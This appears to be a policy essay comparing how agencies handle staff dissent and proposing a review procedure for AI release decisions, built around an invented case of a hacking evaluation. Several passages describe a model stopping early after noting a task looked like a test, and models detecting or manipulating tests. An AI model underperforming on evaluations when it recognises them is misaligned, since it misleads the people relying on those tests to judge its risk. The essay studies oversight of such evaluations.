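The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, created a formal programme for scientific disputes in November 2004, during one of its worst disputes, over the painkiller Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, had linked high doses of the drug to heart attacks. That month he told the Senate Finance Committee that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions. The agency's leaders denied suppressing his work. Merck, the manufacturer, had already withdrawn Vioxx in September, after its own trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

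Graham also complained that the officials who approved a drug also decided later whether to act against it. The NRC has a similar weakness when the head of an office rules on a challenge to that office's work.

By the time of Harrison's review, the FDA's drug centre had an ombudsman to handle disputes. Staff could take an issue to the next level of management, and a manager who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in a memo. The centre's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. Staff who see that a colleague objected and kept their job may be more willing to object themselves.

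The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, lets diplomats send a message disagreeing with policy to the department's leaders. They are entitled to a reply, but nobody has to convene a panel or reconsider the policy. In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that Afghan forces could collapse quickly after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he had read the message and responded. Kabul fell a month later. The channel did get the warning to the top, but a reply does not show how much the warning changed the plan.

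*Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the Project On Government Oversight, reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies, including the FDA's drug centre. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some who had used them said they suffered none. The report found few public cases in which dissent had led to a change or a serious reconsideration. Successes may be under-reported, since a manager who accepts an objection has little reason to announce it.

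### The bodies that assess AI

The EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do not appear to have published any comparable procedure for their own staff. They may have internal ones, but outsiders cannot check whether those require a written answer or an independent reviewer. Their staff can rely on more general rules:

| Body | Parent organisation | General rules | Published procedure for staff who dispute an assessment |
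|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU Staff Regulations | None found |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Civil Service Code | None found |
| CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department | Federal whistleblower law and policies on research | None found |

The European rules are the most specific. An EU official who considers an order irregular, or likely to cause serious difficulties, can tell their superior in writing and must get a written reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the official can raise the matter with the next level of management. If the superior there confirms the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless it is plainly illegal or breaches safety standards. An evaluator whose manager told them to delete a finding could use this rule. It would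 be less useful if the manager left the finding out of a briefing, because the evaluator would have received no order and might never see the briefing.

The AI Act sets up a panel of scientific experts who must have no ties to AI providers that would compromise their judgement. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. The panel gives the Office an outside opinion, but it does not help an employee who disagrees with the Office's own view.

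Britain's Civil Service Code forbids officials to "ignore inconvenient facts" when they advise ministers. An official who thinks a colleague has broken the code can complain within the department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. But an evaluator who uses this route has to allege misconduct, and many disputes about a model will be honest disagreements about what the test results mean. The NRC's procedures let staff say that a conclusion is wrong without accusing anyone.

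For its 2007 report *Federal Research*, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed researchers at NIST and two other US science agencies. Only 25% knew of a way to appeal if their agency refused to let them publish or present their work. About 200 researchers, or 6%, had received such a refusal in the previous five years. The survey is far too old to describe CAISI, but it shows that staff may not know they have a right of appeal, which makes it of little use to them.

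### Access and investment

Reactor operators need a licence and have to admit the NRC's inspectors, but the British and American AI institutes have relied largely on voluntary agreements to test models before release. Like METR, they could lose access after a harsh report, so they have a reason to avoid offending developers that the NRC doesn't have. A manager who worries about this isn't necessarily selfish, since an institute without access can't warn anyone. But managers could make the same argument against any unwelcome finding. The AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model.

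Ministers are a second source of pressure. The British institute belongs to the department responsible for attracting AI investment. In July 2025 that department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. CAISI belongs to a department whose main job is to promote American business. None of this shows that anyone has altered an assessment, but a minister would not need to ask for a change, because staff can see which conclusion would be convenient, as analysts in Washington could in 2002.

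Separating the institutes from these departments would reduce the pressure from ministers, but also move the institutes further from the people who can act on their warnings. A written right to object would be a smaller change. It would leave the minister free to accept a risk for the sake of investment, but make it harder for an official to remove the risk from the assessment first. It should also protect an evaluator who thinks a colleague has exaggerated a danger, since an institute that exists to find dangers may not welcome that objection either.

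An institute would find it hard to copy the NRC's panels exactly. It may have only a few specialists in a field such as biological risks, and all of them may have worked on the disputed assessment. The NRC lets its panels consult outside experts, such as scientists at national laboratories, provided they have no stake in the matter. For AI, many of the best-qualified outsiders work for the developers or hope to, and the test results may be confidential. An institute would need to find and clear a few independent reviewers before a dispute arose, because it would have little time to do so once a developer had set a release date.

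Written procedures also depend on staff believing they can use them safely. The American intelligence agencies' ombudsman and standards did not prevent the dismissals of 2025.

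## A review procedure that carries unwelcome estimates to a decision

Most of the remedies that would protect a regulator's evaluators would also help the testers at an AI developer. A company that adopts only one of them will still lose warnings at other stages, because a dissent in the tester's own words achieves little if the chief executive can ignore it. A developer could combine them into eight steps for deciding whether to release a model:

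| Step | Who does it | Deadline | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the assumption that would change the decision if it were false | Head of testing | Before the final tests start | The author picks an assumption nobody doubts |
| 2. Make a second estimate without seeing the first | A separate review team | 10 working days before release | Both teams rely on the same faulty evidence |
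| 3. Put any dissent in the summary, in the dissenter's words | The dissenter | 7 working days before release | Readers skip it |
| 4. Correct the record when evidence weakens | A named owner for each main piece of evidence | 1 working day after a serious doubt arises | The owner waits for proof |
| 5. Send the dissent directly to the board | The dissenter | Any time; a director replies within 2 working days | Staff are afraid to use the route |
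| 6. Answer the dissent in writing | Chief executive | 2 working days before release | The answer is about the schedule |
| 7. Reassess after certain events | Chief risk officer | Start within 1 working day, finish within 10 | Nobody reports the event |
| 8. Score everyone's forecasts | Internal auditor | 6 months after release | There are too few results to tell skill from luck |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The deadlines are guesses at what would fit between major releases about 110 days apart.

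### One warning, from test to decision

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve more than 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and the developer plans to release a new model in four weeks.

Before the final tests, the head of testing writes down the most important assumption, which is that the model will try as hard in the tests as it would for a customer. She adds that if this is false, the company should not release the model without the stronger safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI, asks for a similar statement in a developer's report on a model. It's better to write the assumption down before the results arrive, because someone who already has a reassuring score has a reason to choose a safe assumption.

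The threshold has to stay fixed too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but it should then report the result under both versions.

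In the invented case, the model solves 11 of the 40 tasks. The testing team estimates a 5% chance that anyone will get it to solve more than 20 within six months of release. The review team receives the same question and the raw transcripts, but not the testing team's answer, since people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. The review team estimates 30%. Ruth, one of its members, has noticed that in nine of the 29 failures the model stopped early after writing that the task looked like a test.

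The review team can agree with the testers, so it is not playing devil's advocate, a role that did little to change minds in the experiments. Embedded outside assessors could make the second estimate instead. Either way, somebody has to compare the two estimates; apparently nobody compared the reports of Australia's two agencies. A simple rule would be to print both estimates on the first page of the summary.

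Ruth then gets 100 words for her dissent, beside the conclusion she disputes, and nobody may edit them. She writes that the score may be too low, describes the nine transcripts and asks for new tests before release. The head of testing, who has to reply underneath, points out that the previous model also failed most of those nine tasks. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't explain why this model stopped early.

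Six working days before the release, the engineer responsible for the hacking test learns that the tool for running code crashed during six of the tasks the model failed. He does not know whether the model would otherwise have solved them. By the end of the next working day, he must tell everyone who received the estimate and list the conclusions that depend on the test. This deadline guards against the kind of delay that followed the Secret Intelligence Service's doubts about its sources. The EU code gives developers longer. They must complete an update within a "reasonable amount of time" and send the updated report to the EU AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

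On the day Ruth's 100 words go into the summary, she also sends them to the director who chairs the board's safety committee. The director has to make sure that the chief executive answers before the release, but does not have to decide who is right.

At Anthropic, such a dissent would probably reach the board later. Under the July version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as under the 2025 version, directors normally see staff comments only after the chief executive has decided. The board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible policy violations, but these would probably not include such a dissent, because Ruth's colleagues have followed the rules, though they may be wrong.

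Directors also have to use the powers they have. Anthropic's trust can require an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one. The trust may have seen no need for a review, but outsiders can't tell whether it decided against one or neglected to consider it.

### The written answer

The chief executive must now change the plan, give evidence that Ruth is wrong, or accept the risk she describes and say why. He must also give his own probability. An answer about the release date, like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly gave two worried employees, would not count.

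British ministers already face something similar when a senior official objects to their spending plans and asks for a written direction. Since 2011 the presumption has been that these directions become public, according to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of them. The Institute for Government (2021) says that ministers who are warned about a policy's value or feasibility normally choose another option. Ministers issued fewer than three directions a year on average over the decade to 2020, but 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The low average suggests that having to sign makes ministers think again, though officials may also avoid asking for a direction unless the case is serious. The 2020 figure shows that the rule does not stop a government determined to act quickly.

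In the invented case, the chief executive puts the chance at 10% and delays the release by six working days while engineers repair the tool and rewrite the tasks to look like ordinary work. The model now solves 17 tasks, far more than the earlier 11, so Ruth was right to doubt the test. But 17 is still below the threshold, so the company releases the model without stronger safeguards, as it had decided, and watches closely for hacking.

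Three months later, another company discloses that a similar model nearly broke into a customer's network. Under the EU code, near misses involving a similar model can be grounds for updating a risk report. So can new tools, further training, changes in how people use the model, and evidence that the original tests were unsound. The chief risk officer therefore has to reassess the model. One way to satisfy the code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. If the chief risk officer misses the ten-day deadline, the company restricts the model's use for hacking-related work until she finishes. In the new assessment, the model solves 19 tasks.

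This rule works only if someone reports the event. Charnock and colleagues point out that many possible triggers are visible only inside the developer, and that there may be pressure to leave a near miss out of a report because it did no harm. The risk officer should therefore also receive security alerts and incident reports directly.

### Scoring the forecasts

After six months the auditor scores the three forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and squares it. Lower is better. Nobody got the model past 20 tasks, so the scores are:

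- testing team: 0.05² = 0.0025
- chief executive: 0.10² = 0.01
- review team: 0.30² = 0.09

The testing team gets the better score, although its test was broken and the model fell only two tasks short of the threshold. If the model had solved two more, the testing team would have scored 0.9025 and the review team a better 0.49. One result is therefore weak evidence about anyone's judgement, just as the absence of weapons in Iraq did not prove that every analyst had reasoned badly. The company needs dozens of forecasts, so it should also ask about frequent events, such as the next model's test scores or the number of serious alarms in a month.

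The code already requires developers to estimate, for each risk they divide into levels, when they will have a model above the highest level they have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions. Companies and officials have discussed combining these estimates into a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast may well be more accurate than most of the individual ones, but each company should keep its own estimate on file, because an average doesn't show whose judgement to trust next time. Companies should not tie pay to the forecasts' scores, or staff may avoid forecasting on difficult questions.

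### The same steps at a regulator

A regulator could follow the same steps with different people. At the EU AI Office, the decision would be whether to investigate or restrict a model. Deadlines would have to run from the day the developer's report arrives, because the code lets companies deliver it as late as the day of release, or sometimes up to 15 business days later if they provide a shorter interim report. The lead evaluator would state the key assumption, a colleague would make a separate estimate, and the head of the Office would answer any dissent within ten working days, much faster than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels. A dissenter would also need a named official outside the Office to write to. Information about how people use a model after its release could trigger a reassessment. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports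 that, at a meeting with companies on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed using such information. The most likely failure is that an evaluator who thinks a model is fairly harmless says nothing, because colleagues have already told ministers that it is dangerous.

### How many warnings get through

A simple calculation shows why the direct line to the board matters so much. Suppose a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each passes it on 70% of the time. The chance that it reaches the board is:

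0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

A second chain of four levels, independent of the first, would raise the chance that at least one copy arrives to 42%. A direct line with a single step that works 70% of the time would raise it to 77%:

- two chains: 1 − (0.76 × 0.76) ≈ 0.42
- one chain and a direct line: 1 − (0.76 × 0.30) ≈ 0.77

All these numbers are illustrative. Extra chains help less when they share a manager. If two chains end with the same executive, the chance of delivery falls to about 40%, and adding more chains that end there could not raise it above 70%. A direct line helps only if people use it. If fear stops half of them, the chance of delivery falls from 77% to about 51%.

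The company could improve the existing chain instead. If a ban on editing dissents raised the share of warnings each level passes on from 70% to 90%, four levels would deliver 66% of them, nearly as many as adding the direct line would. Managers in the chain would also still see the warning and could fix the problem themselves. The two measures work well together, since the ban stops managers from gradually weakening a warning, as happened with Curveball, and the direct line bypasses a manager who does nothing.

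### What false alarms cost

With a direct line to the board, mistaken warnings are as likely to get through as correct ones. If staff raise 40 objections a year and four are right, about 31 would reach the board instead of about 10, and most of those would be wrong.

Someone has to review them, and the reviewers will make mistakes too. If they uphold 80% of the objections that are right and 20% of those that are wrong, the results are:

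- right and upheld: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2
- wrong and upheld: 36 × 0.2 = 7.2
- share of upheld objections that are right: 3.2 / 10.4 ≈ 31%

These numbers are also illustrative, but the pattern is common when most objections are wrong. Even with fairly good reviewers, more than two thirds of the resulting delays would be unnecessary. If a delay completely prevents the harm whenever the objection is right, delaying is worthwhile on average only if that harm would be more than about 3.3 times the loss caused by the delay. If it prevents the harm only half the time, that threshold doubles.

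The company could send every upheld objection to a second, equally good set of reviewers. If the two sets judged independently, about 64% of the objections that survived both reviews would be right, but the reviewers would reject 36% of the correct objections, compared with 20% after one review.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. In this example the first reviewers reject 29.6 objections on average, of which 0.8 (about 2.7%) are right. Delaying for one of these would still be worthwhile if the possible harm were more than 37 times the loss from the delay. The reviewers' rejection should settle the matter for a flaw that might annoy users, but it may not be enough for one that might let a model attack other companies' systems. Reviewers should therefore report how likely they think an objection is to be right, as well as whether they uphold it, and leave the chief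 executive to weigh that likelihood against the possible harm.

### Delay, ritual and leaks

Besides adding six days in the example, the procedure requires two teams to read the same transcripts and managers to write replies. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when auditors return too often, and suggest that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, or between a third and a half of the time between major releases. Auditors should therefore check a sample of decisions afterwards instead of taking part in individual ones. The company can also limit the full procedure to objections that would change the decision if they were right, and treat the rest as ordinary comments.

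A second danger is that people go through the steps without thinking. If every summary must contain a dissent, somebody will invent a harmless one, and the chief executive will learn to answer it with a standard paragraph. Staff should be free to write that they have no objection. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but left known weaknesses unrepaired until attackers used them in 2017. AI developers could check for this problem by recording whether each written answer changed the plan. If no answer has changed the plan after 30 serious objections, an auditor should find out whether the objections are poor or the answers are a formality.

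The written record also makes leaks more damaging, because a dissent about a hacking test, for example, may describe exactly how to misuse the model. When a British ministerial direction has to stay confidential, the official shares it with the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why it is secret and says when it should be possible to publish it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. A developer could likewise send a sensitive dissent to one or two directors and set a date for showing it to more staff.

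Secrecy and delay can also make an answer less useful. In 2015 ministers overruled an official's objection to funding Kids Company, a charity that closed within weeks. The Institute for Government noted that their direction to fund the charity, issued on 29 June, did not become public until 16 July.

Company lawyers may worry more about courts than about leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. A rule that requires written dissents could have the same effect. Staff might argue by telephone and write down only what they are willing to let a judge read. The company can reduce this risk by protecting staff who write dissents, but it cannot promise that a court will never see the documents.

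### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

The British and American governments decided to invade Iraq once, but an AI developer makes release decisions several times a year. The developer can therefore score its forecasts and fix its procedure between releases. Repetition can also make people complacent. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a company would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster. A tester who then raised a warning would be arguing against an apparently perfect record.

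Models are also easier to test than Iraq was to search. Ruth's company settled most of her dispute in six working days, whereas the inspectors in Iraq had to travel to each site and ran out of time. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A low score then doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, just as an empty site didn't prove that Iraq had no weapons, so testers should state how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

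Commercial rivalry had no real counterpart in the decision to invade Iraq, because no other country was about to invade first. Anthropic argues in its policy that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company could report that the industry's overall risk was unacceptably high and still decide to go ahead.

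In that situation a warning can reach the chief executive, who agrees with it and releases the model anyway. A reporting procedure cannot remove the incentive to release the model, but it can make the reasoning easier to check, because a claim about rivals is also an estimate. If a company says a competitor will release an equally dangerous model within three months, a second team can estimate the chance separately, and an auditor can score both forecasts after the three months. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve a risk report when a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. That gives people less directly responsible for the launch a chance to question the comparison.

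There has also been no state inquiry into an AI developer comparable to the inquiries into the war. Prosecutors and regulators can demand some documents from AI companies, but they usually look for breaches of particular laws, and a badly reasoned decision may not break any. A developer that wants others to learn from its mistakes would have to keep the original estimates, every version of the summary and the written answers, preferably with a copy held by someone its executives do not control.

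In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research draws a different lesson from the war, about how a crisis changes which policies a government will consider. Before the attacks of September 2001, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one of several factions in the Bush administration. The attacks made their worldview more persuasive, although Iraq had not carried them out. Shlegeris suggests that an AI disaster could similarly strengthen people who already worry about AI taking over, even if the disaster had a different cause, and that they might then choose bad policies or carry them out badly. He says he is not an expert on the war, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

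If he is right, a disaster could also change which estimates are unwelcome. Before a disaster, the person who struggles to get a hearing is usually the tester who wants a delay. Afterwards, it may be the analyst who thinks a popular emergency ban would not have prevented the accident. Officials would be working quickly and under public pressure in the weeks after a disaster, so they would need a written dissent and an answer to it at least as much as before.
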